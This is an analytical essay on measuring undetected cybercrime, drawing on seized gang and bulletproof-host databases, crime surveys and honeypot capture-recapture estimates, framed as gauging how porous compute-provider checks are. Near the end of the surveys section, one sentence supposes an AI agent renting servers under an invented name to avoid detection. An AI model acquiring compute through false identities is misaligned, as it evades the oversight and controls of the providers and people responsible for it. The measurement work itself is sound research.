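Criminal businesses need records, as other businesses do. A ransomware gang has to know which victims have paid, and a company that rents servers to criminals has to know whose lease is about to end. If police seize these records or somebody leaks them, researchers get a list of victims, customers or servers that includes those no outsider had noticed. They can then check each entry against an outside record, such as police files. If a gang's records list 1,000 victims and 200 of them had gone to the police, the detection probability *d* of police files is 20%.

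This works even if the gang's records are incomplete, as long as the missing victims were as likely to go to the police as the rest. It doesn't work if the police learned about the victims from the gang's records.

### Hive's victims

The finding that about 20% of Hive's victims had reported came from an FBI operation that began in July 2022, when agents secretly gained access to the ransomware gang's control panel. For the next several months the FBI copied decryption keys and offered them to victims, and in January 2023 it shut down the gang's servers. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, gave the figure at a press conference that month, according to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023).

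Wray didn't give the numbers or method behind the 20%, and it isn't clear which victims it refers to. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) took it to cover the seven months of the operation. Attorney General Merrick Garland said the authorities had assisted over 300 victims in that time, while Wray said the FBI had offered keys to over 1,300. The U.S. Department of Justice put the total at more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries. The 20% could therefore mean about 60 reports or about 300. If the FBI counted only reports that reached American authorities, the true share would be higher.

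The operation may have reduced reporting. In one case, before Hive had encrypted anything, the FBI warned a university that the gang was inside its network, so the university had little left to report. Wray didn't explain how the FBI counted such cases.

Despite these problems, Hive's 20% figure is useful. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked, so the figure mostly measures their willingness to report. For a crime that only half of victims notice, the same willingness would give a detection probability of 10%.

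### MaxiDed's servers and customers

MaxiDed's records, unlike Hive's victim records, directly concern a compute chokepoint. MaxiDed was a bulletproof host, a company that knowingly rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints about them. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and seized its database, which covered more than seven years. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed the database in *Platforms in Everything*, with help from the Dutch police's high-tech crime unit.

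MaxiDed was a website where fourteen outside merchants advertised servers that belonged to ordinary hosting companies. It had no network of its own. The merchants ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse they would allow, from pirated films to network scanning. When a customer paid, the merchant rented the server from the hosting company. The researchers traced the servers to 394 such companies. Fifteen of them hosted half of the servers sold for abuse, but the merchants could rent from hundreds of others. So many packages allowed abuse that customers only ever bought about a fifth of them. Allowing abuse added only 40% to 54% to the median price.

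The database lists 308,396 registered users, but most of these accounts seem to have been created artificially in three bursts. Only 6,782 users ever bought a server, and about two thirds of those bought at least one that allowed abuse. MaxiDed offered 23 ways to pay over the years. Its revenue was $3.4 million, including $1.49 million through the online payment service WebMoney and $1.32 million in bitcoin. MaxiDed found PayPal much harder to use during 2015 and dropped it in early 2018, shortly after adding eight cryptocurrencies. Like the pill sellers and booters, MaxiDed's operators evidently had more trouble keeping payment channels than finding servers.

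The database also records when each server went offline, which gives a rare estimate of how often hosting companies act against abusers. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company shut a server down. Of about 9,400 servers sold with permission for abuse, hosting companies shut down 20% before the lease ended. They shut down 16% of the servers sold without such permission, though customers abused some of those too.

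The share of servers lost early was about the same however serious the permitted abuse was, but leases for more serious abuse were shorter. Customers who wanted to send traffic with forged return addresses, a technique used in DDoS attacks, rented for a median of 31 days and lost 19% of their servers early. Those who wanted to share files or stream pirated content rented for 92 days and lost 18%. Servers in the first group were therefore about three times as likely to be shut down on any given day, and at that rate hosting companies would have shut down 47% of them over 92 days. A detection probability for rented servers is therefore of little use without the period it covers.

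The 20% is only a rough guide to how much abuse the hosting companies noticed. Some customers may have done nothing that drew a complaint, and some servers stayed in use despite complaints. After one server's internet address was blocked, MaxiDed's staff gave the customer a new address. They offered to restore another server for a $300 "abuse fee".

If a hosting company detects 20% of passes, the earlier example with 98,000 blocked attempts and 1,000 detected passes gives a porosity of 4.9%. But the 98,000 figure is invented, and we can't replace it with a real one from MaxiDed's data, because Noroozian and colleagues report how many servers the merchants sold but not how often a hosting company turned a merchant away.

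### How much of MaxiDed the abuse feeds listed

Security organisations publish abuse feeds, which are lists of internet addresses and domains involved in spam, phishing or malware. Noroozian and colleagues looked up MaxiDed's customers in several of them:

| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses of customers' servers | 985 | 906 |
| Listed by the feed that caught the most | 8.6% | 4.4% |
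| Listed by any feed, at most | 13.0% | 7.9% |
| Domains hosted on those servers | 3,378 | 3,573 |
| Listed by the feed that caught the most | 6.0% | 19.5% |
| Listed by any feed, at most | 9.8% | 24.0% |

The "at most" rows add up all the feeds as if no two listed the same item. The increase for domains comes almost entirely from one feed, run by Spamhaus, for which the researchers had no 2016 data.

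The researchers found the feeds' coverage disappointing, but failed detection was not the only reason for the gaps. About a third of MaxiDed's customers never bought a server that allowed abuse, and many of the rest wanted one for file sharing or private connections, which these feeds don't cover. The feeds could therefore have caught a much higher share of phishing sites than their overall coverage suggests.

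Another way to find bulletproof hosts is to search public registration records for blocks of addresses that a hosting company has passed on to a reseller, and then look for blocks with a lot of abuse. This also did badly, but for a different reason. The researchers checked ten MaxiDed servers at each of 22 reputable hosting companies. Only 24% of the servers were in a block registered to somebody else, and none of the records named MaxiDed. Any abuse from the other 76% would have counted against the hosting company, mixed in with its honest customers' traffic.

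### LockBit's public list and its private one

The ransomware gang LockBit leases its software to affiliates, criminals who carry out the attacks and pay LockBit a fifth of each ransom. It names victims on a public website to pressure them, and analysts often use such sites to judge how active a gang is. On 7 May 2025 somebody broke into the website that affiliates used and leaked its database, which covered a little over four months. Gray, Manatova and colleagues, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, compared the database with LockBit's public list of victims to check that the leak was genuine.

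LockBit's public site named 39 organisations during those months, although a table in the same paper puts the number at 51. The database contained 118 confirmed victims. Of the 39 named organisations, 29 matched records of ransomware that affiliates had prepared, and 11 had gone on to negotiate. An affiliate could prepare ransomware for a target and never infect it, so between 11 and 29 of the confirmed victims (9% to 25%) were on the public list. Payments help explain the gap, since 18 of the 118 paid and a gang has little reason to name a victim who pays promptly. LockBit may also have named some of the others after the database's records ended.

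The other ten organisations on the public list had no matching record in the database. LockBit may have handled them elsewhere, since its administrator described the leaked system as a minor one. They may also not have been new victims, because after police raids in 2024 the gang had padded its site with old posts and material from other gangs. A public list like this can miss most of a gang's victims and include organisations the gang never attacked.

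LockBit's private records also had gaps. The database should have held 281 victim records, but 35 were missing, mostly in consecutive runs, which suggests somebody deleted them. The database marks 43 affiliates as having paid a $777 joining fee in bitcoin, but the researchers found payments on the blockchain for only ten. LockBit may have waived the fee for the rest.

Missing even one record can lead to a large underestimate of ransom payments. A single ransom of about $2.1 million made up 86% of the $2.46 million that the researchers traced. The database ended before the negotiation did, and they found the payment only by working back from the commission that LockBit received.

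The database includes unsuccessful attempts, which crime records usually lack. Affiliates prepared 1,183 copies of the ransomware, and the paper counts 156 of them (13%) as having reached a victim. Affiliates often made several copies for the same target, so 13% isn't the success rate per target. It also measures how well companies kept attackers out of their networks, not how well hosting companies screen customers.

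### Coverage of sales and coverage of money

Police also seized the database of Hansa Market, a marketplace on the dark web. *Measurement by Proxy* (Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues, 2022) compared it with what researchers could learn by repeatedly copying the market's public pages and treating buyers' reviews as a sign of sales. The copies missed about 46% of the items in the database, and the revenue projected from them was about a quarter of the true $50 million. The missed listings differed from the others in price, popularity and type of product, so multiplying the number of observed listings by a constant would not have corrected the revenue estimate. In simulations, a single copy of the site captured 14% of it on average.

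### How the blockchain revealed DeadBolt's victims

The DeadBolt ransomware gang unintentionally published most of what researchers needed, although police never seized its records. From January 2022, DeadBolt attacked network-attached storage devices, small file servers that many owners connect to the internet. It encrypted the files and replaced the login page with a demand for 0.03 bitcoin, then worth about $1,100, and later asked some victims for 0.05. Most victims got their own Bitcoin address to pay into.

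Anyone who scanned the internet could see these login pages. Between December 2022 and March 2023, Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023), in *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, gathered data from Censys and Shodan, two companies that scan the internet. The researchers collected 4,997 payment addresses, but only 64 had received anything by 12 April 2023.

The researchers found the rest by tracing how DeadBolt delivered decryption keys. After a victim paid, the gang sent 0.0000546 bitcoin to the victim's payment address and attached the key to the transaction. For all 64 addresses, this small deposit came from one of two addresses that the gang controlled, so the researchers looked up every other payment from those two addresses on the public ledger. All had the same form, and they led to 2,418 payment addresses that the scans had missed.

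To find out whether the gang had used other addresses to send keys, the researchers searched more than 15 months of Bitcoin transactions for the same pattern: a single sender, a deposit of exactly 0.0000546 bitcoin, change returned to the sender and a piece of attached data. The search took 16 minutes. After removing matching transactions from an unrelated system, they found one new sending address, which had delivered keys to 18 more payment addresses.

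| Method | Addresses found | Share of final total | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys scans | 50 | 2.0% | $53,152 |
| Censys and Shodan scans | 66 | 2.6% | $63,077 |
| Adding payments from the two known senders | 2,484 | 99.2% | $2,453,532 |
| Adding the search of the whole ledger | 2,503 | 100% | $2,472,845 |

The counts include the gang's sending addresses, which is why the total for the scans is 66 rather than 64. Scans alone would have produced about 2.5% of the final revenue estimate, and even that is probably too high. Only 34 of the addresses from the scans had received a ransom. At 0.05 bitcoin each, those payments come to 1.7 bitcoin, but the scan-based estimate is 2.83. The difference is presumably money that the gang had put into its own sending addresses.

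A Dutch police operation in October 2022 provided a check on the final total. The police sent DeadBolt ransoms with very low transaction fees while the Bitcoin network was congested, received 155 keys automatically, and cancelled the payments before they went through, so the ledger contains these keys but not the ransoms. The scans had found 30 of the 155 addresses. Tracing the two known senders brought the number to 154, and the search of the ledger found the last one. The final list is probably close to complete, although it would miss any keys the gang delivered in a different form.

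The same check shows that detection can vary widely among one gang's victims. The scans found 19% of the addresses in the police operation but only about 1.4% of the roughly 2,345 that had received a ransom. The scans began eleven months after the first attacks, and by then most people who had paid had presumably recovered their files and removed the ransom note.

This creates a problem for another of the paper's estimates, that 0.7% of victims paid. Gomez and colleagues got that figure by dividing the 34 paid addresses by the 4,997 in the scans. If victims who paid disappeared from the scans sooner, the true share is higher. With about 2,345 ransoms paid, a rate of 0.7% would mean that DeadBolt had infected more than 300,000 devices.

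Few gangs are this easy to trace. The usual way to find more of a gang's addresses is to assume that addresses which jointly fund a transaction have the same owner. This method found no new addresses for 40% of the 141 criminal groups that Gomez and colleagues examined, many of which may have been avoiding it on purpose. It can also greatly overstate revenue. Starting from two addresses linked to the CryptoLocker ransomware, it produced an estimate of $528,046. Adding two addresses from an earlier study raised the estimate to $26 billion, partly because one of them was a customer's account at an exchange and the method included other customers' accounts. Similar errors can inflate blockchain companies' totals.

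### Whose records come to light

Police and hackers don't pick criminal groups at random. MaxiDed advertised openly on the ordinary web, and when police seized its servers it was offering 2,921 hosting packages that allowed abuse. None of the five similar hosts in an earlier study offered more than 55. Garland said the Hive operation began with cooperation from victims, and the FBI would have had less to work with if none had come forward. Police and security companies watch large and careless groups more closely, so these groups' crimes are probably more likely than average to enter a record.

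Detection probabilities from seized records are therefore probably too high for offenders in general, which makes porosity estimates too low. If the typical abuser of rented servers were half as likely to be caught as MaxiDed's customers, *d* would be 10% and the porosity in the earlier example would rise from 4.9% to 9.3%.

The bias could go the other way for some groups. MaxiDed survived for seven years, and its merchants could spread their servers over hundreds of companies, which a smaller host might not manage. LockBit's records came from a hacker, so their release didn't depend on victims going to the police. Gomez and colleagues expect coverage to be even worse for most other gangs than for DeadBolt, because internet scans can't detect ransomware on ordinary computers and researchers typically know only one payment address per gang. On balance, an overestimate of *d* seems more likely.

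These figures can't safely be applied to other crimes, because each depends on who was in a position to notice the crime. Hive's victims couldn't open their files and had to decide whether to call the police. A hosting company usually acts only after somebody complains. The figure can vary widely even for the same offender. In 2017 Spamhaus listed 19.5% of the domains on MaxiDed's servers, while PhishTank, which covers only phishing, listed 0.5%.

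A hosting company could get a more relevant figure by searching a seized database for its own servers and checking how many it had already identified as abusive. It would also know how many applications it had refused over the same period. With both numbers, it could estimate how often criminals get past its checks, at least among customers who used a service like MaxiDed. Any of the 394 companies in MaxiDed's data could in principle have done this if the police had given it the list.

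## Victimisation surveys

A victimisation survey estimates crime without using police records. Researchers draw a random sample of people or businesses, ask which crimes they suffered in the past year and scale the answers up to the whole population. The answers can include crimes that victims never reported, and don't depend on how many investigators a police force has or how it codes offences. Interviewers can also ask whether victims told the police, which gives an estimate of how many crimes police records miss.

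### Three official surveys

The Crime Survey for England and Wales covers people aged 16 and over who live in ordinary households. From interviews between July 2025 and June 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that this group experienced 4.5 million frauds in a year, 11% more than in the previous year's survey. Bank and credit account fraud made up 2.8 million of these. ONS also estimated that there were 817,000 incidents of computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses. That was a rise of 23%, but still less than half the 1.8 million estimated for the year to March 2017.

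In the year to September 2024, victims in England and Wales reported only an estimated one in seven frauds and one in fifteen computer misuse offences to the police or to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* (2025) cites these ONS estimates.

The official shares, which presumably come from victims' own answers, are a better guide than newer figures calculated by dividing recorded offences by the survey estimate. The recorded offences include crimes against businesses, which the household survey leaves out, and police forces don't always pass on the reports they receive. Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, has direct reports of 348,944 frauds and 62,241 computer misuse offences for the year to June 2026. Dividing these by the survey estimates gives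 about one in thirteen for both crimes, which for fraud is roughly half the official share.

In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics periodically adds questions about identity theft to its National Crime Victimization Survey. Harrell and Thompson (2023), in *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021*, estimated that 23.9 million people, or 9% of residents aged 16 and over, had been victims in the previous year. In most cases, somebody had misused a card or account the victim already owned. For about 759,000 people, the most recent incident involved only the use of their details to open a new account. This is the closest any of the survey figures comes to a count of passes at a chokepoint, since in each case a provider accepted a customer who was using somebody else's name. It is still a loose match, because the category includes email, social media and telephone accounts, many of which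 involve no identity check.

| Crime | Share that victims reported to police | Crimes or victims per report |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud against individuals, England and Wales | 1 in 7 | 7 |
| Computer misuse against individuals, England and Wales | 1 in 15 | 15 |
| All identity theft, US | 7% | 14 |
| New account opened in the victim's name, US | 24% | 4 |
| Misuse of an existing credit card, US | 3% | 33 |

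The English figures include reports to Action Fraud. Within American identity theft alone, the reporting rate varies eightfold between credit card misuse and new accounts, so the average would be badly wrong for either.

Many identity theft victims went to their bank instead of the police. Harrell and Thompson found that 67% contacted a bank or card company. Among those who didn't tell the police, 57% said somebody had dealt with the problem in another way. The same theft is therefore far more likely to appear in a bank's complaint files than in a police database, so a probability of detection is meaningful only if it specifies which record it refers to.

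The main British source for businesses is the government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, which covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. It found that 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Of 970 businesses asked about their most disruptive incident, 204 said they had reported it to somebody other than an IT provider or parent company. Of those 204, 6% went to the police and 9% to Action Fraud, or roughly 1% and 2% of the 970, ignoring the survey's weights. These rates fall between the Swiss and US Justice Department estimates, but they don't show how often companies report a serious break-in, because the most disruptive incident for 69% of businesses was phishing, usually a fraudulent email, and 72% of those that reported nothing thought the incident too minor.

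### Why victimisation rates run from under 1% to over 60%

Estimates of how many people or companies fall victim to cybercrime differ enormously. The British business survey is enough to show why, because its own results cover almost the whole range:

| What counts as victimisation | Share affected in a year |
|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, large businesses | 69% |
| Any breach or attack, all businesses | 43% |
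| Any cyber crime, all businesses | 19% |
| Any cyber crime except phishing, all businesses | 3% |
| Ransomware crime, all businesses | 1% |
| Virus or other malware crime, all businesses | under 0.5% |

Most of the spread comes from which phishing emails each row includes. A "breach or attack" includes a fraudulent email that somebody noticed and deleted. The same email counts as a cyber crime only if a member of staff engaged with it, for example by opening an attachment, or if the sender targeted that organisation specifically. Excluding all phishing cuts the rate from 19% to 3%.

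The sample also affects the rate. A survey of large companies would give a much higher rate than one of all businesses, most of which are tiny. Large companies may well attract more attacks, but they also have better monitoring, and the survey report suggests that small firms miss more of the attacks on them. A company that buys better detection software can therefore report more attacks the following year even if it suffers no more than before.

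Changes to the questions can create or hide trends. The American identity theft questions changed in 2021 to exclude unsuccessful attempts. The new version also asked separately about the past year and the respondent's whole life, to reduce telescoping, the tendency to remember an old incident as more recent than it was. Harrell and Thompson warn that the results are not comparable with earlier rounds. Even within one survey, similar questions can give different trends. The share of British businesses whose devices attackers targeted with ransomware fell from 3% to 1% in a year, while the share that suffered a ransomware crime, which requires a ransom demand, stayed at 1%.

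Police figures and surveys can also move in opposite directions. In its bulletin for the year to March 2025, ONS estimated that computer misuse against individuals had fallen by 32%, to 692,000 incidents. Over the same period, offences recorded by Action Fraud rose by 36%, from 40,832 to 55,576. Recorded offences rose from about 4% of the survey estimate to 8%. Quetelet's assumption of a constant ratio between known and total crime would have implied a rise in computer misuse when the survey estimated a fall. Sampling error may explain part of the gap, but it would have to be large to explain all of it.

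The survey figures are also subject to some attention effects. In 28% of the hacking incidents that people described for that bulletin, the offender had got the victim's details from a company's customer database. Most people could learn of such a theft only if somebody told them, so hacking could appear to rise in a year when more companies sent out warnings.

### How one answer can add $10 billion

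Surveys are at their weakest when researchers use them to estimate how much money cybercrime costs. The classic critique is Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, which concerns the step from a sample to a national total. If *n* people answer and the population is *N*, the usual estimate is

total loss = (*N*/*n*) × (sum of all the losses that respondents report).

In a survey of 1,000 people representing a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate. That person may be lying or may have misplaced the decimal point. Even if the answer is true, another sample of 1,000 might easily contain nobody with so large a loss, and the estimate would be $10 billion lower. Exaggerated losses also don't cancel out across respondents, because nobody can report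 a negative loss to offset them.

Florêncio and Herley found that a minority of very large answers dominated the estimate in most of the surveys they examined. In some, one or two people's answers made up more than half of it. In slides about their paper, they compared accepting survey answers unchecked to writing software that accepts user input unchecked, which programmers know to avoid.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) reproduces the verdict on cybercrime surveys that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". That is fair for estimates of total losses but too sweeping for estimates of the share of people who experienced a common crime. A yes-or-no question limits how much one respondent can distort the estimate. One false "yes" among 1,000 respondents raises the estimated rate by 0.1 percentage points, which hardly matters if the true rate is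 19%.

Misunderstood questions matter a great deal when surveys measure rare crimes. For about 0.3% of Americans, the only recent incident of identity theft was a thief opening a new account in their name. If another 0.3% of respondents said yes because they misunderstood the question, half the apparent victims would not be victims of this crime. A larger sample would not help, because the number of misunderstandings would grow in proportion.

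Official statisticians have partly adapted to these problems. The British business survey stopped publishing average costs in its latest round because a few organisations could dominate them. It now gives the median cost of the most disruptive incident (£0) and the 95th percentile (£4,000). But it still uses an average to estimate that businesses experience 5.19 million cyber crimes a year, all but about 70,000 of them phishing. Victimised businesses reported an average of 19 crimes each, with a median of three. About 5% reported 100 or more, so they must account for at least a quarter of the total. The survey found 511 victimised businesses, so this group is probably a few dozen respondents at most.

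The American survey still publishes a total loss, $16.4 billion for 2021, along with a mean loss of $1,160 and a median of $200. Its statisticians cap the largest reported losses to protect respondents' privacy, which also limits the effect of any single extreme answer.

ONS reports fraud losses in bands, which show how much a total depends on a few cases. About 3 million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved a loss. In 70% of them the victim lost less than £250, so these losses add up to at most £525 million. The 1% of cases with losses of £10,000 or more add up to at least £300 million, and could easily exceed £525 million if some victims lost much more than £10,000.

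### Using surveys to correct police records

A reporting rate is the most useful thing a survey can add to police data. If victims report one fraud in seven and the police record every report, 1,000 recorded frauds against individuals imply about 7,000 that victims noticed. Repeating the survey each year also helps separate changes in crime from changes in reporting, which police records alone can't do. Reporting rates vary, so each one applies only to one type of crime in one population and period.

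Kleinewiese (2022), in *The Darkfield of Cybercrime*, proposes a systematic version of this comparison called the Data Combination Approach. Researchers would take police data as the benchmark and add survey data on the same crimes, because the two sources miss different cases. The idea is sensible, and the English figures on computer misuse show how misleading one source can be without the other. However, the paper proposes a method and doesn't provide a new estimate of the dark figure.

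Data that measure the same thing are hard to find in practice. Adding the 62,241 recorded computer misuse offences to the 817,000 from the English survey would count many victims twice. Matching individual cases would prevent this double counting, but it may not be possible with police data. Kleinewiese notes that Germany's national police statistics contain no information on victims of cybercrime.

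The sources can complement each other if they cover different victims. The English household survey omits businesses, and the Office for Statistics Regulation calls fraud against businesses the main gap in the official figures. Two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, partly fill this gap with reports from their members, but these reports have the usual faults of administrative records. For example, reports from UK Finance rose by 79% in the year to June 2026, to about a million, and the Office for National Statistics attributes the rise mainly to closer engagement with UK Finance's members.

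Even a perfect combination of survey and police records would miss crimes that victims never noticed. Suppose criminals break into 10,000 home computers, and the owners notice 4,000 of the break-ins and report 400 to the police. A survey would find 4,000 break-ins and a reporting rate of 10%. But the police records would cover only 4% of all the break-ins, and comparing them with the survey would not reveal the 6,000 that the owners never noticed.

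American surveys may soon cover more kinds of cybercrime. The law behind the National Academies' report also led the Bureau of Justice Statistics to study which cybercrimes interviewers can usefully ask about. The bureau's report, *Testing Questions to Measure Cybercrimes on Three Supplements* (2026), recommends new and revised questions on stalking, identity theft and fraud. Better questions would improve the figures for people who know that something happened to them.

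### Abuse with nobody to ask

Somebody who rents a server under a false name may never appear in any survey, however good the questions are. This depends largely on whether the name belongs to a real person, who may eventually find out. In the American survey, 48% of people whose details had been used to open an account or commit other fraud, such as claiming benefits, learned of it from a company or agency other than their bank, and another 6% from a bill or a call about an unpaid one. An impostor who paid every bill on time would set off fewer of these warnings.

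If a customer invents a name, surveyors can interview only the hosting company, which may not know the name is false. The English household survey excludes businesses and crimes without a specific victim. The British business survey includes hosting companies, but its questions are about breaches of an organisation's own systems, and a paying customer who gives a false name hasn't breached those systems.

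Surveys provide better evidence about hijacked computers. In the British business survey, 3% of the businesses that had noticed a breach or attack said that somebody had used their compromised accounts or systems for illicit purposes, which scales up to about 18,000 businesses. Some of these cases may involve stolen computing power, which a business might notice because its cloud bill went up. But a criminal who takes over an existing customer's account avoids the checks on new customers, so these cases don't show how well those checks work.

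Surveys can count stolen names but not invented ones, so a change in criminals' methods can look like a fall in crime. For example, criminals might open 1,000 accounts in one year, 800 with stolen identities and 200 with invented ones. If providers then get better at spotting stolen identities, criminals might open 400 accounts with stolen identities and 600 with invented ones the next year. Even if every identity theft victim noticed and answered truthfully, the survey would show fraudulent accounts falling by half, although criminals got past the checks 1,000 times in both years. An AI agent that needed only a place to run would have good reason to choose an invented name, because nobody would receive a letter about the account.

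For stolen identities, a survey can give a rough lower limit on the number of passes, but porosity also requires the number of attempts that providers blocked. If each of the 759,000 Americans with a new account in their name had one such account, and providers had refused 3 million other applications that used stolen identities, porosity would be about 20%. With 30 million refusals, it would be about 2.5%. The survey result is consistent with both. Asking the public about refused applications wouldn't provide the missing number, because people often never hear of a refused application in their name. The providers that refused the applications have those records.

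## Honeypots, network sensors and estimates from overlapping lists

Police files and surveys depend on somebody noticing a crime. A honeypot avoids this problem because it is a decoy with no legitimate users, so its operator can treat nearly everything that arrives as a probe or an attack. Researchers have relied heavily on honeypots to count DDoS attacks. These should be the form of hidden abuse that sensors can count most reliably, because several teams have counted them independently for years and one has checked its list against records leaked from the criminals.

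### What each kind of sensor records

In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to thousands of public servers and forges the return address, so that the larger replies go to the victim. A typical query to a domain name (DNS) server is about 100 bytes long, and the reply can exceed 2,000. Attackers find usable servers by scanning the internet. A honeypot imitates one of these servers and answers the scan so that attackers will add it to their lists. When an attack starts, the honeypot receives requests that carry the victim's address. It logs them but stops answering after the first few, so it contributes almost nothing to the attack.

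A network telescope is a large block of internet addresses that no computer uses. It records direct attacks, which send traffic straight to the victim, if the attacker forges the return addresses at random, because the victim's machine replies to those addresses and some of the replies reach the telescope. UC San Diego's telescope covers about 12 million addresses, roughly one in 350 of those in the older IPv4 system, so it should receive about one in 350 of the replies. *Merit Network Telescope* (2025) describes a smaller one that has collected traffic since 2005.

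Companies that carry or filter traffic collect different data. They include internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and firms such as Netscout and Akamai that sell protection against attacks.

| Sensor | What it can record | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot posing as a reflector | Reflection attacks by people who have the decoy on their list | Direct attacks |
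| Network telescope | Direct attacks with randomly forged return addresses | Reflection attacks, and direct attacks from genuine addresses |
| Exchange point or protection company | Both kinds | Attacks whose traffic never crosses its equipment |

The number of attacks counted also depends on how researchers separate an attack from a scan. The University of Cambridge's honeypots count an attack once a single sensor has received about five packets with the same victim's address. One version of AmpPot, another honeypot network, requires 100. In *SoK*, a review of DDoS honeypots, Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues (2023) applied both rules to the same three months of Cambridge data. The number of victims differed by only about 15%, from 549,000 to 644,000, but the number of attacks ranged from 4.4 million to 30.3 million, mainly because one way of grouping packets counts an attack once and the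 other counts it again at every sensor it reaches. Victim counts are therefore much easier to compare between studies than attack counts.

### Estimating a population from two lists

Researchers can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology, to estimate how much a set of sensors has missed. Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If a second catch of 100 contains 20 marked fish, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500.

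The same reasoning works for attackers. Let *N* be the unknown number of attackers, *n*₁ the number on the first sensor's list, *n*₂ the number on the second's, and *m* the number on both. If appearing on the first list has no bearing on the chance of appearing on the second, the first sensor should have recorded the same share of the second list as of the whole population:

*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, and therefore *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

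The standard version of the method assumes that the lists are independent, that a given sensor is equally likely to catch every attacker, and that nobody joins or leaves the population between the two counts. The analyst must also be able to tell when two records refer to the same attacker.

Two sensors at neighbouring addresses are not independent, because an attacker who scans addresses in order will find both or neither. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. If many attackers on the first list have retired before the second count, few names match and the estimate is too high. The estimate is also too high when an analyst fails to recognise the same attacker on both lists. The attackers in *Characterizing Large-Scale Adversarial Activities Through Large-Scale Honey-Nets* (2025) alternated between disposable addresses and ones they used repeatedly, and anyone who appears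 on two lists under different addresses looks like two people. Missing half of the true matches doubles the estimate.

Unequal catchability does the most damage when some offenders are careful. Imagine 10,000 attackers and two sensors that work independently of each other:

| | Careless | Careful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a given sensor records each one | 50% | 2% | |
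| Recorded by the first sensor | 1,000 | 160 | 1,160 |
| Recorded by the second sensor | 1,000 | 160 | 1,160 |
| Recorded by both | 500 | 3 | 503 |

The formula gives 1,160 × 1,160 / 503, or about 2,670 attackers. The two lists together contain 1,817 different attackers, so the analyst would conclude that the sensors had caught 68% of the population when they had caught only 18%.

The usual margin of error does not reflect this shortfall. A formula used in one honeypot study gives a margin of about 6% either way, or roughly 2,510 to 2,840. With ten times as many attackers in the same proportions, the margin would be a smaller percentage of the estimate, but the estimate would still be only 27% of the true number.

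The error arises because an attacker who escapes one sensor tends to escape the other. In general, if the average chances of capture are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *c* is the covariance between them across attackers, the formula gives about

*N* / (1 + *c* / (*p*₁*p*₂)).

When *c* is zero, the estimate is right even if some attackers are much easier to catch than others. The estimate is too low when *c* is positive, as in the example, and too high when *c* is negative, which can happen if each sensor tends to catch attackers that the other misses. If the 8,000 careful attackers never touched either sensor, the formula would give exactly 2,000, and adding more sensors of the same kind would not reveal the rest.

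### Claims of near-complete coverage

Thomas, Clayton and Beresford (2017) estimated in *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks* that their honeypots recorded between 85.1% and 96.6% of reflection attacks, depending on the internet protocol the attacker exploited. They had run a median of 65 sensors for 1,010 days and logged 5.18 million attacks. To apply the two-list formula, they split the sensors into two groups and calculated a separate estimate for each day. They put 16 sensors with neighbouring addresses in the same group so that these would not inflate the overlap between the two lists.

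The researchers then ran a much harder test using leaked databases from several booters, which listed the attacks that customers had ordered. They checked how many of those attacks their honeypots had recorded.

| Protocol | Coverage by capture-recapture | Share of Vdos attacks recorded | Share of CMDBooter attacks recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTP (clock synchronisation) | 97% | 91% | 14% |
| CHARGEN (test text) | 96% | | 9% |
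| SSDP (finding devices on a network) | 91% | 27% | 2% |
| DNS (domain names) | 85% | 2% | 1% |

The Vdos records in the table cover August 2015 to September 2016, and the CMDBooter records cover about a month in 2015. The estimate was nearly right for NTP attacks sold by Vdos but badly wrong for its DNS attacks, about 469,000 of which were missing from the honeypots' records. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that if attackers never use the sensors, perhaps because they recognise them or already have enough reflectors, the method cannot estimate how many attacks are missing.

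The average for DNS was also too high because it left out the many days when the two groups of sensors had too little data for an estimate. The researchers thought poor coverage was the likely cause, and leaving those days out favored days when the sensors had worked better. This is another example of survivorship bias, and it is unrelated to careful attackers.

Other teams relied on a simpler argument, known as honeypot convergence. They added their sensors one at a time and counted the new attacks each one recorded. Once extra sensors added almost none, they concluded that they were recording nearly all attacks. The AmpPot team reported in 2015 that ten sensors identified over 90% of attacks, and a team with a larger network reported in 2021 that 150 sensors would capture 99% of attackers' behaviour.

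Nawrocki and colleagues showed that the argument fails because a flattening curve means only that new sensors record the same attacks as the old ones. The curve would also flatten if a large group of attackers never used any of the sensors. How quickly it flattens depends on the order in which sensors are added. When the researchers added the Cambridge sensors in descending order of victims recorded, the first ten found 87% of the NTP victims that the whole network recorded. In 30,000 random orderings, the first 20 sensors found between 39% and 95%.

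The review then compared the Cambridge records with attacks on customers of a large DDoS protection company from November 2021 to January 2022. The honeypots had recorded at most 11% of the attacks that used NTP and 4% of those that used LDAP, a protocol for looking up directory entries. Better detection rules would not have found the missing attacks, because the honeypots had received no packets connected with most of the victims. Even counting a single packet as an attack hardly changed the result. A network that recorded nearly every attack would have recorded most of the attacks on these customers, even though they are not a random sample of the internet.

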